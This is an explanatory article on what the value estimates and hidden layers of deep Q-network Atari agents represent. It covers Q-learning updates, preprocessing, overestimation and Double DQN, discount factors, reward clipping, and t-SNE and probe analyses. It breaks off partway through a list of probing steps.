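# What value networks in deep Q-learning agents represent

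## How a deep Q-network is trained and what it sees

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that plays a video game from the picture on the screen. It takes in a few recent frames and outputs one number for each action the joystick allows, and the agent (the program that plays) takes the action with the highest number. The network learns by trial and error from the screen and the game score, without being given the rules or labels for the objects in the picture. This is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

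Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a larger version on 49 games, with a new network for each game. This version reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them.

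High scores show that the agents play well, but not what their networks' outputs and hidden layers represent. The outputs might estimate future reward, as they are trained to do. The hidden layers might encode the state of the game, including the ball and the enemies. Or both might depend on screen features that merely correlated with reward during training. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some detail about how the network learns and what input it receives.

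### Rewards, returns and Q-values

At each time step the agent receives a screen image, picks an action $a$ and collects a reward $r$. In the Atari experiments the reward is the change in the game score.

The state, $s$, is in theory everything that affects what happens next. The emulator, the program that imitates the console, holds all of this in its memory, but the agent gets only the screen, and a single screen leaves out some of the state. For example, a still image of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore formally define the state as the whole history of screens and actions, and in practice use the last four frames instead. When people ask whether a network encodes the state of the game, they mean the state in the emulator's memory, not the frames the network receives as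 input.

The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The 2015 experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ throughout, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

The quantity that the network has to learn is the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

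$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A Q-value is the network's estimate of this number, written $Q(s,a;\theta)$, with $\theta$ for the network's weights.

### The Q-learning update

Nobody can look up $Q^*$ for an Atari game, so training relies on an identity, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

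The best return from here equals the next reward plus the discounted best return from the next state, $s'$. Correct Q-values satisfy this everywhere. Q-learning measures how far the current estimates are from satisfying it and nudges the weights to close the gap. For each recorded step $(s, a, r, s')$ it forms a target and a squared error:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad L(\theta) = \left(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

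If the episode ends at that step, the target is just $r$. Suppose the network gives 2.0 for moving left, the move earns a reward of 1, and the highest Q-value on the next input is 1.5. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 1.5 = 2.485$. The estimate is 0.485 below the target, so the update raises it a little.

Only $r$ in this target comes from the game. The rest is the network's own estimate one step later. Unlike in supervised learning, the targets change as the weights change, which can make training oscillate or diverge. Mnih and colleagues used two methods to counter this. First, the agent stores its last million steps in a replay memory and trains on random batches of 32, which breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames. Second, the weights $\theta^-$ in the target come from an older copy of the network. *DQN 3.0*, the code DeepMind released for the 2015 experiments, refreshes this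 copy every 10,000 steps.

Some smaller training choices also affect what a Q-value can mean. The error applies only to the output for the action the agent took. The outputs for the other actions shift through shared weights, so an action the agent rarely tries gets little direct correction. In games with a life counter, losing a life ends the training episode, so the network learns to estimate the return only up to the next lost life.

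The rewards used in training also differ from the game's own. Atari scores vary enormously in scale, and the researchers wanted to use the same learning rate for every game, so they clipped every reward during training to lie between −1 and 1. Any gain in score becomes 1, any loss becomes −1, and zero stays zero. They evaluated the agents on real scores, but the Q-values estimate a return built from clipped rewards, so they don't predict the game score.

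### One frame on its way through the network

An Atari frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in colour, and the console draws 60 of them per second. The 2015 pipeline first sets each pixel to the brighter of its values in the current frame and the one before. Some Atari games draw certain objects only on every other frame, and without this step they would flicker in and out of the input. The 2013 version had no such step, and in Space Invaders the enemy lasers were invisible to the agent because they blinked in time with the frames it received. Mnih and colleagues had to change the timing for that one game.

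Next the pipeline keeps only the luminance, so objects of different colour but equal brightness become the same shade of grey. Then it shrinks the frame to 84 by 84 pixels.

The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, making 15 decisions a second. The network's input is a stack of the last four processed frames, which span about a fifth of a second, enough to show which way a ball is travelling. At each decision, a new frame replaces the oldest one. Each input therefore contains $84 \times 84 \times 4$, or 28,224, brightness values.

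The network starts with three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Every layer before the output layer sets negative responses to zero.

| Layer of the 2015 network | What it consists of | Size of its output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moving 4 at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 |
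| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 |
| Fully connected | 512 units, each connected to everything below | 512 |
| Output | one unit per action | 4 to 18 |

A unit in the third convolutional layer draws on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels, as the filter sizes imply. Anything that requires combining the top of the screen with the bottom has to happen in the 512 units after it. Those units are also the last stop before the output, where each Q-value is a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant. This is why studies of what a DQN has learned so often go to that layer. (The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 units.)

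The agent then takes the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value. During training, it sometimes takes a random action instead, so that it keeps reaching situations it would avoid if it always followed its current estimates. The chance of a random action falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then stays at 10%. During evaluation, it is 5%. The update uses the highest Q-value among the next actions, so the network learns the value of greedy play even though the agent sometimes acts randomly.

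### Whether the score display reaches the network

Most Atari games print the score on the screen. If those digits are in the input, the network receives a running total of past rewards, and its value estimates could come to depend on it. The 2013 and 2015 papers differ in whether the input includes the score.

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 110 by 84 pixels, then cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that "roughly captures the playing area". They cropped it because their graphics-card software required square images. This removed 26 of the 110 rows, but they do not state which ones. The crop probably removed the score in games such as Breakout, which shows it along the top, but the published description is not detailed enough to confirm this for every game.

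The 2015 DQN did not crop the frame. The paper describes rescaling it to 84 by 84, and the preprocessing file in *DQN 3.0* only converts the image to luminance and scales it. This squashes the picture, shrinking the height by a factor of 2.5 and the width by 1.9, but keeps the score strip. A blog post about an independent replication, *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games* (2016), also concluded that the score was kept in 2015 and apparently cropped in 2013, though its author found the later choice "a bit odd".

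A network's Q-values can depend on the score display only if its input includes the digits, as the 2015 input does. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) used DQNs that received the score pixels and suggested training an agent without them for comparison.

### Q-networks and critics

Much of the evidence about what value networks learn comes from agents of another kind. An actor-critic agent has two outputs. The policy output (the actor) gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws its actions from those probabilities. The critic gives a single number for the whole state, an estimate of the return from there on if the agent keeps playing as it does now:

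$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

Training an actor-critic agent makes actions more probable when they turn out better than the critic predicted, and less probable when they turn out worse. After training, deleting the critic would not change how the agent plays. But a Q-network has no separate policy, so its value estimates alone determine every action that is not random.

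In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) compared DQN and two of its descendants with PPO and IMPALA, two widely used methods that train a policy directly, alongside a critic. All of these agents except IMPALA used the 2015 convolutional network. A PPO agent and a DQN can therefore process the same pixels through layers of the same design and differ only in what they are trained to do.

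Evidence about critics is relevant to Q-networks, within limits, because both learn to predict return. If a critic's estimate rises and falls with some feature of the background, a Q-network trained on pixels could make the same error, though this doesn't show that any particular DQN has made it. Evidence about how an actor-critic agent *behaves* is weaker still, because the behaviour comes from the policy output, and the critic may have judged the situation correctly. Where the two outputs share hidden layers, it can also be hard to tell which output a feature in those layers serves.

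A greedy agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so a screen feature that adds 5 to every Q-value would make the estimates badly wrong without changing the agent's choice. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether a feature changes the overall level of the Q-values and whether it changes the differences between actions.

### Three meanings of "represent"

To say that a network "represents" something can mean at least three things, and a good deal of disagreement comes from sliding between them.

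Saying that a Q-value "represents" the return can mean that the loss pushes the Q-value towards the return during training. One can check this by reading the code. It is true even of a badly trained network whose Q-values are all wrong, so this is a fairly weak sense of the word.

Saying that a value network represents something can also mean that a researcher can decode it from the hidden layers. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a known game variable, such as the ball's horizontal position, from the hidden activations. If the probe works on frames it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information. Since the ball's position was already in the input pixels, a successful probe shows that the layers have kept it in a form a small model can read, but not whether the network uses it to compute its output.

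A statement about what the network sees can also be about what its output causally depends on. Testing such a statement requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the game state, the screen or the network, made to see whether the output or the behaviour changes. Blüml and colleagues intervene by overwriting the emulator's memory. In Pong, they hold the opponent's paddle still while the ball travels towards the agent. A saliency map, a picture marking the input pixels to which the output is most sensitive, gives more limited evidence of dependence. Zahavy and colleagues compute theirs from the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in brightness. A bright patch over a paddle shows that those pixels affect the output, but not what information the network takes from them.

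On the first screen of Breakout, the missing bricks completely determine the score because each brick is worth a fixed number of points. A probe could therefore read the score very accurately from the 512 hidden units even if those units responded only to the bricks and not to the digits in the score display. To test whether the Q-values depend on the digits, one has to change the digits without changing the bricks.

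## The view that Q-values measure discounted future reward

In the textbook account, each output of a Q-network estimates a return. Training only fits the outputs to a target made up of a reward and a discounted estimate of later reward. On this view, an output of 17 predicts about 17 units of discounted future reward.

Although most of the target is the network's own estimate, the outputs can't agree with each other everywhere and still be unrelated to reward. The Bellman equation has only one solution, $Q^*$, as François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst note in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A short derivation shows how closely this ties the outputs to the return.

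Suppose a network's Q-values miss the Bellman equation by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and let $d$ be the largest gap between them and $Q^*$. The estimates enter the right-hand side of the equation only through the term $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, so a gap of $d$ in the estimates becomes a gap of at most $\gamma d$ in the targets. Therefore $d \le \varepsilon + \gamma d$, or

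$$d \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If the Bellman error $\varepsilon$ is zero, the Q-values equal $Q^*$. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a Bellman error of 0.05 per step allows the Q-values to be off by as much as 5. A small Bellman error therefore doesn't guarantee accurate Q-values when $\gamma$ is close to 1, and training penalizes the error only in situations that the agent has stored in its replay memory.

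### Value estimates in Breakout and Pong

In their 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues plotted a trained DQN's value estimates over short stretches of play. In Breakout, the estimate is about 17 while the agent is clearing the lowest bricks, and it peaks each time the agent clears a brick. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top of the screen, and passes 23 once the ball is bouncing above the bricks.

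Because rewards are clipped, every brick counts as 1 in training, even though the upper rows score more points in the game. The rise in this trace from 17 to 23 must therefore come from an increase in the rate at which bricks will disappear, rather than from the upper bricks being worth more. Breaking one brick every six decisions forever would give a value of about 17, and breaking one every four or five decisions would give about 23.

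The Pong trace is better evidence because it shows the actions separately. As the ball comes towards the agent's paddle, all the Q-values are around 0.7. The value of "up" then stays high while the value of "down" drops to −0.9, because moving down at that point would miss the ball and lose a point. After the agent returns the ball, the values climb towards 1 as the ball nears the opponent's edge of the screen. In both cases, the estimates change before the reward arrives.

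However, these are hand-picked clips from two games, and a curve can rise and fall at the right moments even if its values are far too high throughout.

### How estimates compare with the returns agents obtain

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compared the size of DQN's Q-values with the discounted rewards the agent actually received. They trained DQNs with the 2015 network and settings. At regular points during training, they ran the agent for 125,000 steps and averaged the highest Q-values across those steps. After training, they ran the best version of the agent and computed the discounted return that followed each state it visited. If the network were unbiased, its average estimate at the end of training would match the average return.

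DQN's estimates ended up higher than the returns, sometimes enormously. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported overestimation to varying degrees in all 49 games they tested, and plotted six of them in detail.

The overestimation comes from the maximum in the training target. Suppose four actions are each worth 10, and the network estimates them at 9, 10, 10 and 11. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the highest one, so the target for the previous state is calculated from 11 instead of 10. The same thing happens one step further back, and the error spreads to earlier states.

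Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $m$ actions have the same true value and the errors average to zero, with a mean squared error of $C$, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. The excess is typically larger than this minimum. When the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the expected excess is $(m-1)/(m+1)$, which is 0.6 for a game with four actions and 0.89 for one with eighteen. The bias arises whatever the source of the errors. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats it as a property of the DQN algorithm.

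Their remedy, Double DQN, splits the maximum into two steps. The current network picks the next action, and the older copy of the network supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \operatorname{argmax}_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

If the current network happens to overrate an action, the older copy is less likely to overrate it by the same amount. This one change brought the estimates much closer to the returns, and the agents also played better. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

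Random actions during the measurement might explain part of the gap between DQN's Q-values and its actual returns, but they can't explain most of it. Q-values estimate the return from greedy play, so any random actions would lower the returns and make an accurate network look optimistic. But the researchers measured Double DQN in the same way and found a much smaller gap.

The errors did not always hurt play. In Pong, DQN overestimated values slightly and still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its estimates began to rise sharply. Overestimating every value by the same amount would have been harmless, so the errors in those two games must have differed between actions or between the situations those actions lead to.

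Double DQN only partly removes overestimation. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, repeated the comparison on 57 games and found that Double DQN still overestimates in every one except Montezuma's Revenge. (Van Hasselt's agents never scored a point in that game, so there may have been little value to overestimate.) The older copy of the network is too similar to the current one to act as an independent check. They therefore trained two Q-functions on top of shared hidden layers, with each evaluating the actions the other chose. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47.

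Giving each Q-function its own network lowered the estimates further, often to below the actual returns. Those agents scored lower than the ones with shared layers but higher than Double DQN. More accurate estimates and better play don't reliably go together.

Zahavy and colleagues also found wrong value predictions at the start of games, where blank frames fill the four-frame input. Together, the measurements support a weaker claim than the textbook one. A DQN's output tracks the return well enough to guide play, but its absolute level is usually too high, and one can't read it as a number of rewards without checking.

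### The discount factor decides which quantity the network estimates

Even perfect Q-values would give the return for only one discount factor. Changing $\gamma$ changes the correct values, although the game, the screen and the rewards stay the same.

The DQN agents make 15 decisions per second of play, so it's easy to convert $\gamma$ into time. The usual measure is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$.

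| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1 second away | 10 seconds away | 60 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 decisions (1.3 s) | 0.46 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 (used in DQN) | 100 decisions (6.7 s) | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 decisions (67 s) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.41 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count toward the return. If rewards came in at a steady rate and $\gamma = 0.99$, 63% of the return would come from the first 100 decisions and the rest from later ones. But a reward one minute away has almost no influence on a DQN's correct Q-values, and many Atari games last several minutes.

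The horizon also limits the correct values. Clipped reward is at most 1 per decision, so no true return can exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A DQN output above 100 is therefore an overestimate in any game, which can be detected without running the agent.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) also treats $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving each step. A reward 150 decisions away has weight $0.99^{150} = 0.22$, which is also the chance of getting that far if the game has a 1% chance of ending at every decision. So a correct Q-value at $\gamma = 0.99$ equals the *undiscounted* reward that the agent could expect in a version of the game that, unlike the real Atari game, shuts down at random after 6.7 seconds on average.

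Changing the discount factor can also change the greedy action. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) work through two small decision problems by hand. In one, going left gives a reward of 10 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 200 after four more steps, so its value is $200\gamma^4$. Going right is better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.47.

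In the other problem, left again gives a reward of 10, but right gives 0, then 50, then −50. The value of right is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives the 50 little weight, and a far-sighted one goes left because it gives the later −50 almost as much weight as the 50. These problems involve no neural network, and they show that two agents with exactly correct Q-values can still choose different actions if their discount factors differ.

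Discounting has a milder effect of this kind in Breakout. A brick adds the same number of points to the final score whenever the ball breaks it, but at $\gamma = 0.99$, earlier points count for more. As Zahavy and colleagues point out, this makes it more attractive to dig a tunnel and let the ball clear bricks quickly from above.

### What reward clipping removes

The network also can't measure differences in reward that clipping removes during training. In the version of Pacman that Zahavy and colleagues studied, an ordinary pellet is worth 1 point, a bonus pellet in the corner of the maze is worth 5, and a bonus box that appears now and then is worth 100. Clipping changes all of these rewards to 1, so a perfect Q-network trained on them would count the box the same as an ordinary pellet.

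Zahavy and colleagues found that their DQN gave lower values to states with the box on screen, and they attributed this to reward clipping. Clipping explains why the box adds so little value, but it doesn't seem to explain why these states have lower values than states without the box. The box may tend to appear when few pellets are left or when the ghosts are close. Training the same agent on unclipped rewards would help to separate these explanations.

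Their other example is Seaquest, in which the player uses a submarine to shoot enemies and rescue divers. At the start, an enemy is worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50. Each time the player surfaces with six divers, both amounts go up, to maximums of 90 and 1,000. So a diver can be worth eleven times as much as an enemy, and clipping removes the difference.

The DQN mostly shot enemies and never collected more than two divers. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board. Zahavy and colleagues state that clipping diminishes the divers' bonus, but they don't measure how much of the behaviour this explains, and there are at least two other possible explanations. Shooting an enemy is rewarded immediately, while the divers' bonus comes only after the player has collected six and surfaced. If that takes 30 seconds, discounting alone cuts the bonus to about 1% of its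 size. Also, an agent that never collects six divers never receives the bonus, so its replay memory contains no examples of it for the network to learn from.

Reward clipping also makes a high estimate ambiguous. A Q-value of 20 in Seaquest might represent shooting twenty low-scoring enemies or making rescues worth thousands of points.

### Why designers don't simply choose a higher discount factor

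People choose $\gamma = 0.99$ more to help the agent learn than to reflect what they want from it, so it looks like an odd choice if they care about the final score.

François-Lavet and colleagues tested this on DQNs by raising $\gamma$ after every 250,000 steps, using the rule $\gamma_{k+1} = 1 - 0.98(1-\gamma_k)$. It reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95. Compared with a constant 0.99, this schedule sped up learning in four of the five games they tried. In Q\*bert, the average score at 20 million steps was 13,031 instead of 7,960. Much of that advantage was gone by 50 million steps, when the agent with the rising schedule scored 13,997 and the constant agent scored 12,958. The gains were larger when they also lowered the learning rate over time.

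When $\gamma$ kept rising past 0.99, scores in Q\*bert and Seaquest got much worse, and the average value estimates showed severe overestimation. This fits the error bound $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which grows tenfold when $\gamma$ goes from 0.99 to 0.999.

The same trade-off appears outside games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), Double DQN agents learn to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs. Larger discount factors helped with planning over long runs but made learning less stable. The default of 0.99 gave the most effective learning when combined with a suitable reward shift.

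A lower $\gamma$ can also help for a statistical reason, even when learning is stable, as *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) argues. An agent that has seen little of its environment has only a rough model to plan with. With $\gamma = 0$, it takes the action with the best immediate reward, and errors in the model's predictions of what happens next don't affect its choice. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could look best, depending on the model's errors, so the agent has more chances to pick one that looks good only by accident. This is overfitting, or fitting the quirks of a sample. A lower $\gamma$ limits which policies can look best, but it also makes the agent neglect late rewards that matter, so the best setting depends on how much data the agent has.

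Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, made the connection to value learning more explicit. A regularizer is a penalty added in training to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Take the error that a critic learns from, and replace $\gamma$ by a smaller $\gamma_0$:

$$r + \gamma_0 V(s') - V(s) = \big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big] - (\gamma - \gamma_0)\,V(s')$$

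The term in brackets is the ordinary error at the original discount. The extra term pulls the estimate down when the next state's value is positive and up when it is negative, so lowering the discount factor is like keeping the original one and adding a penalty that shrinks values towards zero. In the experiments, how well this worked depended on the amount and distribution of the data.

The textbook view is still correct that the network estimates a discounted return, but the discount is partly a training aid. Setting $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a point in ten seconds only a fifth of the weight of a point now, which doesn't mean that the later point matters that much less.

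### Agents that learn several discount factors

One response is to estimate the return at many discount factors at once. Fedus and colleagues did this partly to imitate how people and animals discount delayed rewards. Many people would take \$1 million today over \$1.1 million tomorrow, but choose \$1.1 million in 366 days over \$1 million in 365. No single $\gamma$ can produce this reversal, but hyperbolic discounting can, because it gives a reward at delay $t$ the weight $1/(1+kt)$.

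Q-learning depends on a constant $\gamma$, so one can't just put the new weights into the Bellman equation. But an average over constant discounts works. For $k = 1$,

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

so averaging the Q-values of a given policy evenly over every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 gives its hyperbolic Q-value. Fedus and colleagues approximated the integral with a finite set of discount factors.

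The first test was a toy problem with a single decision. The agent chooses among paths, and longer paths end in larger rewards but carry a greater risk of dying on the way. The level of risk changes from one episode to the next, and the agent can't observe it. The hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. Yet an agent with $\gamma = 0.975$ still chose the right path, so its behaviour didn't reveal that its values were wrong.

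On Atari, the hyperbolic agent was Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, with the extra outputs added. It outperformed plain Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. But a control agent that learned Q-values for all the discount factors and acted on only one set did nearly as well. The benefit came from learning the extra Q-values and had little to do with choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

In this agent, the outputs for all the discount factors use the same last hidden layer, each with its own set of weights. That layer must therefore carry enough information to estimate the return over both a second and a minute, which a single discounted sum wouldn't provide. An ordinary DQN is trained for only one horizon, so its last hidden layer might not carry as much information.

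Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split the estimate up instead. They worked with PPO critics, not Q-networks. Their critic has one output for the return at a small discount factor, and further outputs for the *difference* that each step up to a larger one makes:

$$W_z(s) = V_{\gamma_z}(s) - V_{\gamma_{z-1}}(s)$$

The outputs sum to the full value. Each difference satisfies its own Bellman equation, in which a term from the next shorter time-scale serves as the reward, so the critic can learn the short-term parts first.

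The split makes a value trace more informative, since a single curve would mix the short-term and long-term components. In one recorded episode, the long-term component began to fall well before the agent lost a life, while the short-term component continued to follow nearby rewards. The method improved scores in several games with frequent rewards, such as Q\*bert and H.E.R.O., but did worse than standard PPO in Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, where rewards are rarer. *Composite Q-learning* (2019) extends the split to value estimates for individual actions, but again in an agent with a separate policy.

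Agent57, which Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, was the first agent to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It learns Q-values for a family of policies that differ in their discount factor and in the size of their bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. A separate selection rule learns which policy to use for the next episode. For most of these policies, the Q-value estimates future novelty bonuses as well as future game reward.

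More recently, Samiei and colleagues let the agent learn how to mix its discount factors depending on the state. They worked in small grid worlds and stored Q-values in lookup tables instead of deep networks. The best horizon varied with the task, from 16 or 32 steps when rewards were plentiful to around 128 when the agent had to reach a large prize before it vanished. In the prize task, about half the runs put most weight on poor discount factors, although the agent still learned to get the prize. In the other two tasks, the learned mix usually favoured suitable ones. An output that blends horizons differently in each state is harder to interpret than a DQN's, because the same number can reflect rewards over a few steps in one state and a few hundred in another.

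### Accurate estimates leave the features open

Suppose none of these problems applied, and a Q-network's output matched the true discounted return on every frame it trained on. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, two networks that give the same outputs on those frames have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

The Breakout agent's value estimate correctly rises just before the ball breaks through. One network might produce this rise by combining the ball's path with the gap in the bricks. Another might respond to how many bricks are missing overall, since in practice a breakthrough comes at about the same stage of every game. The two networks' value traces could look identical. Comparing their estimates with the returns wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would retraining both at a different $\gamma$, since the correct values would change in the same way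 for each. Their estimates would differ on a screen with many bricks missing and no gap, which an agent that always digs a tunnel may never have encountered in training.

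## The view that the hidden layers encode the state of the game

Different features can produce the same Q-values, so the hidden layers need separate study. One view is that they come to encode the state of the game, such as the ball's position and direction or the submarine's remaining oxygen. A DQN is not trained to output these things, but the return depends on them, so a network that predicts the return well across many different screens may end up encoding them.

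Zahavy and colleagues hold a strong version of this view. They conclude that a DQN learns an internal model of the game without being trained to. Their evidence comes from mapping the last hidden layer, as Mnih and colleagues had done in 2015.

### Maps of the last hidden layer

Mnih and colleagues let a trained DQN play Space Invaders for two hours and recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in each state. They plotted these activations on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE. This method converts the distance between two states' activations into a probability that the states are neighbours, does the same for their distance on the map, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities roughly agree. Close neighbours on the map usually have similar activations, but the distance between widely separated groups means little.

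Many neighbouring points came from screens that look alike, but others came from screens that look different and have similar values. Near the end of a level, for example, the orange bunkers that shelter the player no longer matter much, and screens with different bunkers were close together.

Some of this order follows from the network's design. If $h(s)$ stands for the 512 activations, each Q-value is $w_a \cdot h(s) + b_a$, where $w_a$ holds the output weights for action $a$. For any two states,

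$$|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)| \le \|w_a\| \, \|h(s) - h(s')\|$$

So two states with very different Q-values can't have nearly identical activations, and a map coloured by value will look at least somewhat orderly for any DQN. Distinctions between states of *similar* value are more informative, because the network doesn't need them to produce its outputs.

Zahavy and colleagues looked for such distinctions in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game they recorded 512 activations for each of 120,000 states. They reduced these to 50 numbers per state with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then mapped the states with t-SNE. They wrote code to extract facts from the frames, such as the paddle's position or the oxygen level, and coloured the map by each one.

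In Breakout, three clusters contain the states in which the agent is digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall. They differ in whether the ball is heading for the tunnel, on the right, or bouncing back after hitting bricks. The agent stays within these three clusters until the tunnel is open, then moves to clusters that differ in whether the ball is above or below the bricks.

One of the later clusters comes from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through the wall before the tunnel is complete. The network values these states as highly as those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation follows the game's dynamics and not only the pixels. The high values are evidence that the network doesn't look only for an open column of bricks. But the ball is visible above the wall, and the agent scores quickly from there however the ball got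 through, so the network could value these states correctly from the picture alone.

The Seaquest map is better evidence. It separates states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carries a diver. A diver doesn't raise the value estimate in this agent, so value can't explain the separation by diver. When oxygen runs low, the agent surfaces to refill if it has a diver on board. Without one, it would lose a life by surfacing, and it stays just below the surface and keeps shooting. Information about the diver therefore seems to affect the differences between Q-values while leaving their overall level about the same.

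In Pacman, the states in a cluster share a location in the maze and a pattern of remaining pellets. The agent also collects the four bonus pellets in a regular order and at very specific times, which makes the clusters hard to interpret. If every game follows nearly the same route, then location, remaining pellets and elapsed time all change together, and a cluster that matches one will match the others.

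### A simplified model built from the clusters

Zahavy and colleagues also automated the analysis with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), a simplified model of the agent's play in which 15 to 25 clusters replace the 120,000 states.

Each state has three coordinates: its two positions on the t-SNE map and its value estimate. The clustering method groups nearby points and also takes into account the states just before and after, so that a single odd frame doesn't jump to another cluster. A move from cluster $c_i$ to cluster $c_j$ counts as one skill. From the recorded games, the researchers estimate how often the agent makes each move ($P_{ij}$), how many steps it takes ($k_{ij}$) and how much discounted reward it earns on the way ($R_{ij}$). The value of a cluster is then

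$$v(c_i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} v(c_j)\right)$$

These values were very close to the DQN's own average estimates for each cluster. The researchers also built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better than theirs. Neither result is very strong evidence for an internal model. The value estimate was one of the clustering coordinates, so each cluster contained states of similar value. Random clusters are also easy to beat, and clusters made from raw pixels would have been a harder comparison.

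In a further test, the researchers split 100 recorded games into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and estimated the agent's transitions between clusters in each. In 60 new games, they ejected the agent, as if handing over to a human, once its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring group. The games without an ejection scored above the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. Since the agent's play hadn't changed, the gain shows that its path through the clusters partly predicts its final score.

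### Similar activations or similar pixels

Frames a fifteenth of a second apart look almost the same, and most networks, trained or not, will give them similar activations. A t-SNE map of raw frames or of an untrained network's activations might therefore show clusters too. Zahavy and colleagues don't report either map.

The diver in Seaquest is the hardest case for this objection, because only a few pixels show whether the submarine is carrying one. But the agent plays differently when the submarine is carrying a diver, so the submarine's position and the oxygen bar probably differ too.

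Some evidence suggests that the later layers do more than copy the picture. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) uses centred kernel alignment to compare the layers of a trained DQN. The score is near 1 if two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar and near 0 if they don't. The first three layers were almost alike, but the last two had scores close to 0 with the earlier ones. Training had produced something specialised in the last two layers, though the score doesn't indicate what it was.

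*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar limitation. It examines general properties of representations, such as diversity and orthogonality, including in Rainbow agents on Atari. These properties don't show whether a representation encodes the ball or the enemies.

### Reading game variables with linear probes

A probe gives a more direct answer, but it needs labels for what is happening in the game. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) provided such labels for 22 games. The Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory (RAM), and programmers used particular bytes for particular things, such as the ball's horizontal position. The researchers read annotated versions of the games' code and matched about 300 bytes across these games to their meanings. Breakout has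 35 of these labelled bytes, most of which record whether a given block is still there.

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an encoder, the part of a network that turns a frame into a list of numbers (256 of them here), and then freeze its weights.
2. Play the game and save each frame together with its memory bytes.
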